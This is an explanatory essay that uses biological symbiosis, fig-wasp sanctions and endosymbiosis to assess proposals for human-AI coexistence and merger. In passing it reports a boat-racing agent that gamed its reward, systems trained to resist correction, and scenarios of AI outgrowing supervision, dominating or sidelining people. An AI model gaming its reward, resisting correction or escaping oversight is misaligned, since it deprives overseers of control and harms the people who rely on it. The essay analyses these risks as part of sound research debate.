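# Mutualism, symbiosis and the holobiont as models for human-AI coexistence

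## What do biologists mean by symbiosis, mutualism and the holobiont?

In biology, symbiosis is a close and lasting association between unlike organisms, such as a coral and the algae that live in its cells. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider applied the word to computing in his 1960 paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed from the same branch of biology to describe how people and intelligent machines might live together. Some hope for a partnership that benefits both. Others expect people and machines to merge into one evolving unit, and a third group warns of parasitism, or of a dependence that leaves people worse off. Each view draws on a biological idea with its own definitions, evidence and disputes.

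### De Bary's definition

The German botanist Heinrich Anton de Bary brought the word "symbiosis" into biology in 1878, in a lecture to natural scientists and physicians at Cassel. A colleague, Albert Bernhard Frank, had used the similar term *Symbiotismus* a year earlier. *English translation of Heinrich Anton de Bary's 1878 speech* (Oulhen, Schulz and Carrier, 2016) renders de Bary's definition as "the living together of differently named organisms", meaning organisms of different species. *Symbiosis in the microbial world* (Raina, Eme and colleagues, 2018) quotes the more familiar English wording, "the living together of unlike organisms".

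Neither wording requires that any of the organisms benefit. De Bary's first example, which he called the best known, was the parasite that spends its whole life in or on another species and takes all its food from it. He then described less harmful relationships, in which small animals keep larger ones clean by eating their shed skin and feathers, or live on scraps of their meals. The case that had prompted the lecture was *Azolla*, a floating fern with a colony of the blue-green alga *Anabaena* in a small cavity in every leaf. De Bary thought it likely that plants of this kind sheltered their algae, but he admitted that he had no evidence of mutual benefit. He proposed only two broad categories, antagonistic and mutualistic symbiosis, and added that no exact boundary separates them.

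Under de Bary's definition, a tapeworm and the animal it feeds on have a symbiosis. Biologists later argued for generations about whether the word should include parasites. According to *Structural plasticity in root-fungal symbioses*, a review of the fungi that live in plant roots, that argument is over and current textbooks use the broad sense. But Webster (2014), in *Cooperation, communication, and co-evolution*, observes that "microbial symbiont" most commonly means a microbe that benefits its host, and in everyday speech symbiosis means only cooperation.

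### Gains and losses

Biologists classify symbioses by whether each partner helps, harms or has no effect on the other. In mutualism, both partners benefit. In commensalism, one benefits and the other is unaffected. In parasitism, one benefits and the other is harmed. *A new lexicon in the age of microbiome research* gives fitness as the usual measure of these effects, meaning roughly an organism's success in surviving and leaving offspring.

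A small calculation, with population size as a stand-in for fitness, shows how the signs work. Suppose that a host species would settle at 100 individuals if it lived alone, and that its partner species would do the same. Write N1 for the number of hosts and N2 for the number of partners. Let *a* be the change in host numbers that each partner individual brings about, and *b* the change in partner numbers that each host brings about. At equilibrium, when neither population is growing or shrinking:

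N1 = 100 + a·N2

N2 = 100 + b·N1

Substituting each equation into the other gives N1 = 100(1 + a)/(1 − ab) and N2 = 100(1 + b)/(1 − ab).

| Relationship | a | b | Hosts (N1) | Partners (N2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Mutualism | 0.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 200 |
| Commensalism | 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 150 |
| Parasitism | −0.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 120 |

The value of *b* is the same in the last three rows, so each host benefits a parasite as much as it would a mutualist. The parasite still has the smallest population of the three because it shrinks the host population. It does better than it would alone, but the host does much worse.

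In a mutualism, each species' gains feed back to it through the other. One extra host supports *b* extra partners, those partners support *ab* extra hosts, and so on. While *ab* is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and both populations level off. With *a* and *b* both at 0.9, they level off at 1,000 of each species. Once *ab* reaches 1, the equations have no positive solution, and both populations in the model grow without limit. Real populations run out of food or space first, so the fixed values of *a* and *b* are only an approximation.

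The signs can also change with conditions. *A Developing Symbiosis*, a review for ecologists and microbiome scientists, places parasitism, commensalism and mutualism on a continuum, and a pair may move along it as its environment changes. The standard case is coral, a colony of small animals that house single-celled algae inside their own cells, sometimes more than one type at a time. Skillings, in *Holobionts and the Ecology of Organisms*, compares two types. In normal conditions, young corals with "clade C" algae grow two to three times as fast as those with "clade D". In hot water, where corals often lose their algae and turn white (bleaching), corals with clade D do better, but over the long term they grow and reproduce less. Skillings takes this as a sign that the algae switch between mutualist and parasite. The growth figures alone show only that clade D is the worse partner in cool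 water. To call it a parasite, one would want to compare those corals with corals that had no algae, but most corals cannot survive for long without them.

### Who can live alone, and how partners travel

That last difficulty arises because many partnerships are obligate, meaning the partners cannot live or reproduce without each other, as facultative partners can. A partnership may also be obligate for one side and facultative for the other. The classic example, already in de Bary's lecture, is the lichen, a fungus with algae enclosed in its body. When botanists sow the fungal spores without the alga, small fungi grow but soon die, while the alga usually lives well on its own. The fungus makes up most of the lichen and the alga perhaps a tenth or less, so de Bary remarked that here the host depends on the tenant.

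The equations can represent this dependence if the population the fungus can sustain alone is set to 0 instead of 100. With N1 as the alga, N2 as the fungus and both effects still at 0.5, the alga settles at about 133 and the fungus at about 67. The alga drops back to 100 if the fungus is removed, but the fungus dies out without the alga. Dependence is different from benefit, because a lineage can lose the ability to live alone without ever having become better off.

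Partners also differ in how they reach the next generation. In vertical transmission, a parent passes the partner to its offspring, as a human egg cell passes on its mitochondria, the structures in which cells use oxygen to release energy from food. In horizontal transmission, each new host acquires its partners from the surroundings or from unrelated hosts. According to Skillings, most corals collect their algae from the sea, but many species that brood their young place algae in the egg. Vertical transmission ties the partner's prospects to the host's, because a partner that travels only in eggs leaves no descendants if the host has none, whereas one that travels horizontally can leave a failing host and prosper in another. A host can also depend on a partner it does not inherit, as when a coral cannot live without algae but has to collect them anew in every generation.

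### Margulis and the merging of cells

In some partnerships, the partners have merged into a new kind of organism, a process biologists call symbiogenesis. The best evidence for it lies inside the cells of animals, plants and fungi. These cells have a nucleus, and nearly all have mitochondria. The cells of plants and algae also contain chloroplasts, which carry out photosynthesis. Early in the twentieth century, the Russian botanist Konstantin Mereschkowsky proposed that chloroplasts descend from free-living cyanobacteria, which de Bary knew as blue-green algae. Sato recounts in *Complex origins of chloroplast membranes with photosynthetic machineries* that the idea had no impact on biology for half a century.

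The American biologist Lynn Margulis, then publishing as Lynn Sagan, revived the endosymbiont hypothesis in 1967 in a paper that more than a dozen journals had reportedly rejected. She argued, as Gray (2017) explains in *Lynn Margulis and the endosymbiont hypothesis*, that as oxygen accumulated in the atmosphere, a microbe that could not use it took in a bacterium that could. This helped the host survive, and the relationship became obligate as the bacterium evolved into the mitochondrion. At various later times, these new cells took in cyanobacteria, which became chloroplasts. Margulis also proposed a third merger, with a swimming bacterium, to explain the whip-like flagella of many cells and the apparatus that separates chromosomes during cell division.

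Her opponents held that all these structures had developed from within the cell, and the argument ran through the 1970s and into the 1980s until genetic evidence settled it. Mitochondria and chloroplasts have small genomes of their own, whose genes should most resemble those in the nucleus if the structures developed from within, or those of free-living bacteria if they were captured bacteria. Linda Bonen, a technician who had helped to develop one technique for making the comparison, brought it to the Canadian laboratory of the biochemist Ford Doolittle. Doolittle described the technique in an interview with Gitschier, in *The Philosophical Approach*. The researchers fed radioactive phosphorus to a culture of cells, extracted the RNA (a molecule that cells copy from their genes), cut it up with enzymes and spread the fragments out into a pattern like a fingerprint. Comparisons of RNA and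 of some chloroplast genes placed the chloroplast among the cyanobacteria.

Biologists took longer to accept that the mitochondrion came from a bacterium, because mitochondrial genomes vary so much between groups of organisms that some doubted it. The jakobids, a group of single-celled organisms, provided helpful evidence because their mitochondrial genome is rich in genes and looks like a shrunken bacterial one. Gray now regards the case for a single bacterial origin as compelling. The former bacterium has lost its cell wall and most of its genes. Some of those genes moved to the nucleus, and the cell makes their proteins and sends many of them back to the mitochondrion. Biologists still disagree about what the original host was and when the merger took place.

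*A community perspective on the concept of marine holobionts* (Dittami, Arboleda and colleagues, 2021) summarises Margulis's broader view that evolution has worked mainly through leaps in which organisms merged into new forms, and only secondarily through the gradual accumulation of mutations. That claim did not win general acceptance, partly because biologists searched for a genome in the flagellum, her third proposed merger, and did not find the kind of evidence that had decided the other two cases. The evidence also supports few mergers. Margulis had expected chloroplasts to have arisen several times, but the current consensus in Gray's account is one origin for the mitochondrion and one primary origin for the chloroplast, after which some lineages acquired chloroplasts second-hand by taking in whole algae. These events changed the history of life, but they do not explain why one species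 of finch or oak differs from the next, which biologists attribute to mutation and the reshuffling of inherited genes. Lazcano (2017), in *Symbiosis and cell evolution*, describes Margulis's career as an effort to show that symbiosis is pervasive in nature. Later research has supported her on that point, but symbiosis can be pervasive even if mergers are very rare.

### From the holobiont to the hologenome

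A holobiont is a host together with the microbes that live in or on it, and biologists have invented the term twice. Baedke, Fábregas-Tejeda and Nieves Delgado (2020), in *The holobiont concept before Margulis*, trace it to the German theoretical biologist Adolf Meyer-Abich, who introduced it in 1943 and then developed a theory of evolutionary change through "holobiosis". Biologists had almost completely forgotten his theory by 1991, when Margulis independently coined the same word. She called an individual organism a "biont" and defined a holobiont as a "symbiont compound of recognizable bionts" (quoted in Goulet, Erill and colleagues, 2020, *Conceptualization of the Holobiont Paradigm as It Pertains to Corals*). At first the term referred to a host with a single inherited symbiont, according to *Host-microbiota interactions*, a review of the concept's history and methods.

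Coral researchers adopted the word about a decade later and widened it to include bacteria, fungi and viruses as well as the coral animal and its algae. Skillings cites estimates of 3,000 to 6,000 bacterial species associated with corals. Some of these bacteria supply nitrogen or keep pathogens out, but most of the fungi and viruses are probably parasites. A microbe therefore doesn't have to help the coral to be part of the holobiont. The boundary is also partly a matter of choice. Goulet and colleagues include any microbes that live in the coral's body, mucus and skeleton, but exclude the crabs and shrimp among its branches, even those that are mutualists of the coral.

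Research on corals also led to the idea of the hologenome, which means all the genes of a holobiont, the host's and the microbes' together. Some coral diseases seemed to result from a change in the whole microbial community instead of an invasion by one pathogen, as *What is the hologenome concept of evolution?* explains. Eugene Rosenberg, a microbiologist at Tel Aviv University, was studying corals that had become resistant to a bacterium that bleached them, and he and his colleagues attributed the resistance to newly acquired microbes. If so, a coral could adapt within its lifetime without any change in its own genes. Rosenberg and Ilana Zilber-Rosenberg extended this idea to all animals and plants, using the word hologenome. The molecular biologist Richard Jefferson had used the same word in 1994, and Rosenberg came to it independently, according to Nautilus' *When Evolution Is Infectious*.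 Most of the human hologenome is microbial. In *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years*, Rosenberg and Zilber-Rosenberg (2018) put the gut microbes' share at about nine million genes, some 400 times the number of human genes.

The two researchers published their full theory in 2008 and based it on four generalisations. All animals and plants have symbiotic microbes. Those microbes pass from one generation to the next. The association affects how well the holobiont survives and reproduces in its environment. The hologenome can vary through changes in the host's genes or in the microbes, and the microbes can change much faster when conditions turn harsh. The researchers concluded that the holobiont with its hologenome "should be considered a unit of selection in evolution", meaning an entity on which natural selection acts as a whole. Other biologists dispute this conclusion, including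 Douglas and Inkpen in *The holobiont is not a useful model for most host-microbiome interactions*.

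## Could people and AI remain partners that both gain?

Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) opens with a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, and the wasp's larvae live inside the fig and have no other food, so the mutualism is obligate for both species. Licklider defines symbiosis in nearly the same words as de Bary, but he adds that the living together is "cooperative", which excludes parasites.

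### What Licklider expected

Licklider placed his partnership between two kinds of system that he did not count as symbiosis. The first was the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he took from an author named North, in which the human operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extends the operator's arm or eye. The second was the large computer-centred control system that was meant to be fully automatic but fell short. Its operators were there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever had proved infeasible to automate.

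In the spring and summer of 1957, Licklider kept a record of his own work to see where a computer could be useful. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. Once he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, each of which measured the ratio of speech to noise differently. He spent several hours converting the figures, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to attempt by whether the clerical work was feasible. Licklider knew that one man's record is weak evidence about scientists in general, but it explains why he most wanted help with preparation.

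In Licklider's division of the work, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, judge the results and handle very improbable events. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and draw graphs. It might also attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but with "a clearly secondary status". Licklider judged the partnership by how well the pair would think together. He named no gain for the computer, and it is hard to identify one for a computer of 1960 that compares with the food a fig tree provides for the wasp's young.

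Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most tasks, and he was willing to concede that they would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

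### Who does what in 2026

By November 2026, some researchers had almost reversed Licklider's division of labour. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for an algorithm that did this without random choices and whose running time grew only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three researchers as saying that AI "entirely generated" the main ideas, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked, simplified and clarified the work, and presumably chose the problem. People therefore still set the goal and evaluated the result, as Licklider had proposed, but left the hypotheses to AI.

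Other papers from the same month describe a more even split. *Pairwise Reconnection for Cost-Distance Steiner Trees* (2026), on a related network problem, started from an improved algorithm in a master's thesis. ChatGPT suggested a different formulation, which made the analysis simpler and the result stronger, while the author developed several of the main arguments. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that its authors developed the ideas behind two theorems in discussion with ChatGPT and verified everything themselves.

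Software is also taking over part of the checking. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof came with a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. When Aaronson wrote *The Mathocalypse* (2026) the next day, apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the proofs, if any. Mathematicians can still gain understanding from the partnership by studying such a proof, but the machine does not need that understanding from them. Mathematics is a special case, because few other fields have a mechanical test of whether an answer is right.

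### Symbiosis as the aim of alignment

Several recent writers nevertheless make symbiosis the goal of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They mean different things by "symbiosis".

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance". People would get memory, prediction and physical help from AI systems, and would provide them with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. The mutualism is conditional because the exchange can turn into exploitation. Governance consists of the laws, monitoring and means of reversal that prevent this. Chakraborty claims that similar conditions keep biological and human–AI partnerships stable, not that AI is literally another species.

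The model begins with a score for how well a person and an AI system match:

m = ½ [ n·s / (|n||s| + ε) + n′·s′ / (|n′||s′| + ε) ]

Here *n* lists what the person needs and *s* what the AI system supplies, while *n′* lists what the system needs and *s′* what the person supplies. The product *n·s* is the sum of the matching entries multiplied together. Dividing by the magnitudes of the two lists keeps each fraction between 0 and 1, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If the system supplies exactly what the person needs and gets nothing back, the first fraction is close to 1 and the second is 0, so *m* is about ½. It is also about ½ if the person does all the giving, so a wholly one-sided relationship can get half the maximum score. Quantity also has little effect on the score. A person who supplies a hundredth as much in the same proportions scores almost the same, unless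 the amounts are so small that ε matters.

Chakraborty then defines an overall measure of coexistence:

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC

The letters stand for safety (S), mutual usefulness (U), reversibility (R), the AI systems' freedom to develop (D) and conflict (C), and the Greek letters are weights. The model assumes that society always moves in whatever direction raises J fastest, which gives the equation

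dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

where *x* stands for the state of every person and AI system, *b* is outside support and the last term stops runaway growth. The matrix A adds together self-limitation, governance and conflict, and subtracts mutual benefit. Chakraborty proves that if the added terms are large enough compared with the benefit, society settles into the same state wherever it starts. The condition does the same job as keeping *ab* below 1 in the two-species equations of the first section, where it stopped the partners' gains from feeding on each other without limit.

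The proof shows that society settles down, but people may still be badly off when it does. A larger conflict term makes the proof's condition easier to meet, just as more governance does. Assuming that society always moves towards higher J also leaves out the main difficulty, which is that partners in nature have no common measure that they both raise. Each lineage evolves whatever leaves it more descendants, even at the other's expense. Chakraborty acknowledges that the model does not yet capture strategic adaptation or hidden information.

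A simpler simulation follows human welfare, AI development, governance and conflict over time, with these results:

| Setting | Coexistence index | Domination index | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate governance | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| No governance | 0.320 | 0.452 | 0.374 |
| Excessive governance | 0.352 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

Chakraborty also ran the model from a grid of 1,225 starting points. About 52.5 per cent led to coexistence, 40.5 per cent to domination by AI and 7 per cent to a state of low benefit. AI usually dominated when it began at a high level of development. These percentages depend on the range of starting points and on assumed parameters that the paper does not list, so they are not real-world probabilities. The simulation shows that the theory can produce the outcomes it describes, and Chakraborty claims no more than that.

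In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use "symbiosis" to mean people and AI living in harmony under values they have worked out together. They are writing about AI that matches or far exceeds human intelligence, because less capable systems could not help design those values. They argue that such an AI would have no good reason to keep to conventional human values, so people would have to change too, for instance by respecting its privacy. Their plan combines outside supervision of AI with giving it an inner disposition to care about others, based on self-awareness and empathy. They want people to keep the final decision, but they expect superintelligence to outgrow direct human supervision. The plan therefore depends heavily on instilling empathy while AI is still controllable, and Zeng and colleagues accept that nothing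 guarantees harmony.

Civic AI's *Pack 6* has the more modest aim of keeping the relationship at the mutualistic end of symbiosis, a term it uses in de Bary's wide sense, which includes parasitism. Its model is the *kami* of Shinto, a spirit that belongs to one river or grove and does not try to rule the forest. An AI system has no such nature, so its builders would have to give it a limited purpose, a cap on computing power, a date for review or retirement and a plan for handing over its duties. The system could not widen its role without fresh local consent. *Pack 6* concedes that useful systems tend to become permanent, and that caps and timers do little if training has rewarded a system for persisting or resisting correction. Its test is whether a community keeps the practical ability to leave as well as the legal right.

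### What keeps a mutualism stable

Every mutualism is open to cheats, which biologists define as individuals that take the benefits without providing the service in return. If cheats leave more offspring than cooperating partners, they should spread until the partnership breaks down. Yet many mutualisms have lasted for millions of years, and biologists have found several reasons.

Partner choice, in which individuals seek out partners that deliver and leave those that do not, can hold a partnership together. Shared fate can too, as when a microbe passes only from parent to offspring. In a complete merger, neither side has a separate future. Fig trees and their wasps have little of either protection. A female wasp usually dies inside the fig where she lays her eggs, and her daughters fly to another tree, so she and the tree never deal with each other again. Fig trees rely instead on host sanctions,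 in which the host cuts the rewards of partners that fail to deliver.

*Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism* (Jandér and Herre, 2010) examined six fig species near the Panama Canal. A fig is a closed cluster of flowers. The female wasp crawls in, pollinates the flowers and lays eggs in some of them. Each flower yields either a seed or a wasp, so the tree loses a seed for every larva. In two of the species, departing wasps get covered in pollen without any effort. In the other four, the wasp gathers pollen with her front legs, carries it in pockets on her body and places it on the flowers of the next fig. A wasp that skipped this work could still lay her eggs.

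The researchers opened nearly ripe figs and removed the male flowers, so that the young female wasps emerged without pollen. They enclosed fresh figs in mesh bags and put one female, with or without pollen, into each fig. Then they counted how many figs the trees dropped and how many young wasps emerged from the rest. Pollen made no difference in the two fig species whose wasps pollinate without effort. In the other four, the trees dropped more of the unpollinated figs, or fewer wasps developed in those they kept, or both. In *Ficus citrifolia*, an unpollinated fig was 2.8 per cent as likely to mature as a pollinated one, and those that matured produced 4.9 per cent as many young. Together, these reduced a pollen-free wasp's success to about 0.14 per cent of a normal wasp's. In *Ficus popenoei*, a pollen-free wasp had 67 per cent of a normal wasp's success.

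Jandér and Herre also caught 2,151 wild wasps from the two species whose wasps pollinate without effort, and all of them carried pollen. About 5 per cent of *F. popenoei* wasps carried none, compared with about 0.5 per cent in the other three species, which had stronger sanctions. A comparison of four species cannot establish that weak sanctions cause cheating, and the researchers did not know whether wasps inherit the tendency. *F. popenoei* wasps were also less likely to have a fig to themselves (about 7 per cent did, compared with 52 per cent for *F. citrifolia*), so a wasp without pollen could often benefit from the pollen that others brought.

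Sanctions take different forms in other figs. *Discriminative host sanctions in a fig-wasp mutualism* (2014) reports that in *Ficus racemosa* the losses inside unpollinated figs fall mainly on female wasp offspring. In the experiments reported in *Foundress numbers and the timing of selective events*, trees dropped figs with pollen-free wasps no more often than other figs, so any sanction had to come later. The tree doesn't need to recognise a cheat in any of these cases. Jandér and Herre suspect it sends its resources to the figs that benefit it most.

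The method works because the wasp has nowhere else to breed, and because a tree with many figs can lose one without much harm. Civic AI's plan shares some of these features, since a community with several small, replaceable systems can drop one that fails. Chakraborty writes about sanctions and exit, but the equations include no way for people to choose or leave a partner. Zeng and colleagues rely on something closer to shared fate, because an AI with real concern for people would do badly by its own standards if they suffered.

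Customers can already cancel an AI service, and developers can retrain or withdraw a model. But the company bears the financial loss, and the system changes only if the company changes it. Sanctions are also harder to target when several AI agents share a job and the person in charge sees only the joint result, much as a fig tree may fail to single out one wasp among many in the same fig.

### What people have to offer

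Sanctions deter a partner only if it needs what the other side can withhold. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that advanced AI would need very little from people. Trading favours makes sense only while each side has something to give, and people seldom cooperate with ravens, which have little to offer them. Kinship wouldn't help either, since people are more closely related to cows than to AI. A group of AI systems that included people would lose out to one that didn't, unless the people added something of value. Hendrycks concluded that cooperation would probably arise among AI systems and leave people out. He put more hope in measures that people would have to impose, such as training objectives, internal checks that act like a conscience, and institutions that band together to control a dominant party.

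In the two-species equations, let N1 be the number of people and N2 the number of AI systems, with each system adding 0.5 to the number of people. If people add nothing in return, the numbers settle at 150 people and 100 systems. This is commensalism, and people benefit from it. But people also use land and energy that AI systems could use. If each person reduces the number of systems by 0.1, the numbers become about 143 and 86. The systems would then be better off without people, who would be parasites by the biologist's definition, and nothing in the relationship itself would give the systems a reason to continue it.

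AI has not reached that point. As Chakraborty points out, it still depends on people for electricity, maintenance and permission to operate. The mathematics papers support Hendrycks only on the supply of ideas, and only in mathematics. They also suggest that Licklider's interim could end at different times for different kinds of work.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument from individual systems to whole societies, claiming that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and a company has a reason to listen to workers who could leave. If AI can do the work, those reasons weaken. People could lose their influence gradually, without a sudden leap in AI or any hostile system. A strike, like the fig tree's sanctions, works by withholding something the partner needs,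 so it fails once the employer no longer needs the strikers.

This argument applies to all three proposals, because they rely on institutions to keep the partnership fair. Chakraborty's proof treats governance as fixed and gives no reason why those who govern would keep protecting people they no longer need. Civic AI comes closest to an answer by making local institutions custodians of the systems that affect them. A union, for example, could veto changes to a triage system that its members work alongside. But a community that rejects one local system is still affected by the governments and companies that use others. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a fair objection to any long forecast, but the mathematical results of autumn 2026 give no sign of an interruption so far.

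### Setting the incentives

Supporters of partnership can reply that people design AI. Fig trees had to evolve sanctions against a wasp whose interests were already fixed, but developers can choose what to reward in training, test a system before release and withdraw it afterwards. They might even build a system whose aims include people's welfare, so that it gains whenever people do. Hendrycks's own remedies depend on developers having this control, so his argument counts more against waiting for mutualism to appear by itself than against trying to build it.

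The reply depends on developers being able to turn what they want into a reward and get a system that pursues it. Hendrycks describes an AI agent trained on a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The agent learned to circle past the same three targets, which scored more than following the course, and it never finished the race. An agent can therefore succeed at its reward without being useful to people, and this may be harder to notice in more capable agents.

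Developers must also want users to benefit. A company under pressure from competitors may train a system to keep its users coming back, whether or not they are better off. The system and the company would then succeed or fail together, regardless of how the users fared.

Finally, people have to remain able to withhold what the system needs. If a hospital runs everything on one AI system and its staff no longer know how to work without it, switching the system off may do more harm than putting up with its faults.

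## Could people and AI become a single evolutionary individual?

The partners in a mutualism remain separate organisms, even when neither can live without the other. Fig trees and their wasps, for example, each produce their own offspring. Some biologists have asked whether people and AI could go further and merge, as two microbes did when they gave rise to the cells of animals and plants. Biologists call this kind of merger an evolutionary transition in individuality, in which separate entities become parts of a new unit that reproduces and evolves as one.

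### What a transition requires

Natural selection can act on a group of individuals if they vary, if their differences affect how many offspring they leave, and if the offspring resemble their parents. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey explains that honeybee colonies meet these conditions. Colonies differ from one another and produce new colonies, which resemble the old ones because each descends from a single queen.

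For a person and an AI system to become an individual in this sense, the pair would have to meet the same conditions. Suppose that pairs score 100 on average for some trait, while the pairs that leave children average 110. Breeders predict the change in the next generation with the equation

R = h²S

where S is the advantage of the successful parents, here 10, and h² is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit. If h² is 0.5, the next generation of pairs will average 105. If h² is 0, it will average 100, no matter how much the trait helped the parents.

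When unlike partners merge, heredity is the hardest condition to explain, because something has to keep the descendants of both partners together. In the ancestor of complex cells, one microbe ended up inside the other, so they could no longer reproduce separately. A human child, however, inherits genes from both parents but may use a different AI system from theirs.

### Bacteria that had to stay mixed

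Selection among pairs works only once pairs inherit traits, so it cannot explain how that inheritance began. Rainey's solution is "ecological scaffolding", in which outside conditions provide what the group cannot yet provide for itself. He imagines a pond where bacteria need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by forming mats around reeds. The gaps between the reeds keep the mats apart. When a mat grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat settle on the empty reed and start a new mat like the one they came from. The mats now vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although the bacteria have evolved no way of reproducing as a group.

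Rainey also reports an experiment with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. The researchers put equal numbers of both into 60 small wells, where the mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they chose 30 of these communities to reproduce and discarded the others. They took two samples of about 100 cells from each chosen community and put each in a fresh well, which brought the total back to 60. In one version they chose the communities at random, and in the other they chose the yellowest.

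After 35 cycles, or ten weeks, green cells had taken over every community in the random version because they grew faster. When the researchers chose the yellowest communities, the mixture persisted. Random sampling also disrupted the mixture. If a well is exactly half green, about one in four random samples of 100 cells will be off by more than five percentage points, so many new communities began with a different mix from their parents.

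Selection among communities can therefore outweigh an advantage within them. But the two strains did not become one individual, since the researchers did all the selecting and nothing suggests that the mixture would have lasted without them. Rainey expects that further selection would favour cells whose interactions restore the balance, so that communities would come to resemble their parents unaided. The experiment did not reach that stage, but an earlier mathematical model by Rainey and his colleagues did, and the resemblance lasted after they removed the outside conditions.

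### AI passed from parent to child

Laws and customs could provide the scaffolding for people. In Rainey's example, a law requires everyone to have a personal AI device and requires parents to copy its contents onto a new device for each child. The child therefore inherits both the parents' genes and an AI system shaped by their lives. Selection could then act on the pair without anyone building AI into eggs or sperm. Rainey notes that parents already hand down phones with their apps and data still on them.

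The device would depend on people from the start, and Rainey expects that selection would soon make people depend on the device. He suggests that children might do best to inherit AI from only one parent, as they do mitochondria, because two competing versions could conflict and harm the child. He also worries that a government or religious group could alter what parents pass on for its own ends.

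Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". A government could impose the rule quickly, but selection would take much longer. Thirty-five human generations of 25 years each would last 875 years, compared with ten weeks for the bacteria. Selection would probably be weaker too. The researchers eliminated half of the communities in every cycle, whereas an AI device would have to affect how many children its owner had. A company that sent the same update to every device could also erase the differences between families on which selection depends. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, by the editors of the journal issue in which Rainey's paper appeared, groups the paper with the issue's "more speculative" contributions.

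Rainey considers the objection that hammers also affect survival and pass from parent to child. He replies that AI, unlike a hammer, can learn from its user and respond immediately. This might help people and AI adapt to each other faster, but his argument depends mostly on the rule of inheritance. A book of family remedies would meet the same conditions if parents had to revise and copy it for every child.

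### Three routes to a merger

In September 2025, Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, published a more general version of the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Its opening, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), describes a global AI system that does not replicate but learns from people and shapes them in turn. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), people might handle reproduction and supply energy while AI managed information. Rainey and Hochberg see early signs of this in the way AI influences people's choice of partner and career, and in the way people rely on it for memory and decisions.

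These are signs of influence and dependence, both of which can grow without any person-AI pair producing another such pair. A single global AI system also fits the 2023 requirements poorly, because children would have no differences between AI systems to inherit.

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, addresses this problem by separating three routes. "Autogenic" means that the new component comes from within a lineage, as AI comes from human activity, whereas the ancestor of the mitochondrion came from outside. Transmissible cancers are a partial precedent for a new lineage arising inside an old one. The facial tumours of Tasmanian devils began as one animal's own cells and became a separate lineage that spreads from devil to devil, though that lineage remained a parasite.

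Current language models broadly fit the route in which AI persists without reproducing. Developers retrain them and carry improvements into the next version. They may change which people thrive, but Rainey largely excludes them from full individuality because a person and an AI do not reproduce as a unit. An exception might arise if institutions allowed people to have children only in combination with a particular AI system.

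Another route begins with AI systems that copy themselves, vary and evolve as separate lineages. They could form lasting partnerships with people, but they could also evolve conflicting interests, and people would then need to be able to sanction them or choose among partners. In the remaining route, the one from 2023, children inherit AI as part of their development. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

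He also applies the idea to companies, which vary and compete but do not normally reproduce. If AI held a company's routines, knowledge and training methods, someone could copy the AI to a new site and recruit staff there, producing a second company much like the first. Competition might then favour the companies that copied themselves most reliably, and those companies would tend to keep employees who followed the AI's routines.

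*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* rejects this kind of extension, arguing that social systems typically lack independent reproduction at the group level and that relaxing the requirement for it could make the theory incoherent. Rainey keeps the requirement and describes how companies might come to meet it. But although restaurant chains already copy their methods from one branch to the next, head office can change all the branches at once. Selection could build on a branch's peculiarities only if the branch passed them on to new branches.

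### The fate of the mitochondrion

Rainey's main warning is that people might not end up as the controlling partner. In his account of the first complex cells, the nucleus came from an archaeon, a type of microbe distinct from bacteria. Its bacterial partner became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy but is controlled by the nucleus. Having created AI would not guarantee people control. Selection would favour whichever arrangement helped the combination reproduce, so people could end up like the mitochondrion, essential but subordinate.

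Hochberg is calmer about such a change, describing it in the Max Planck Institute's announcement as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" because many earlier transitions involved a loss of autonomy but produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a stable organisation can still be bad for its parts, which matters here because people, unlike mitochondria, care about their own welfare.

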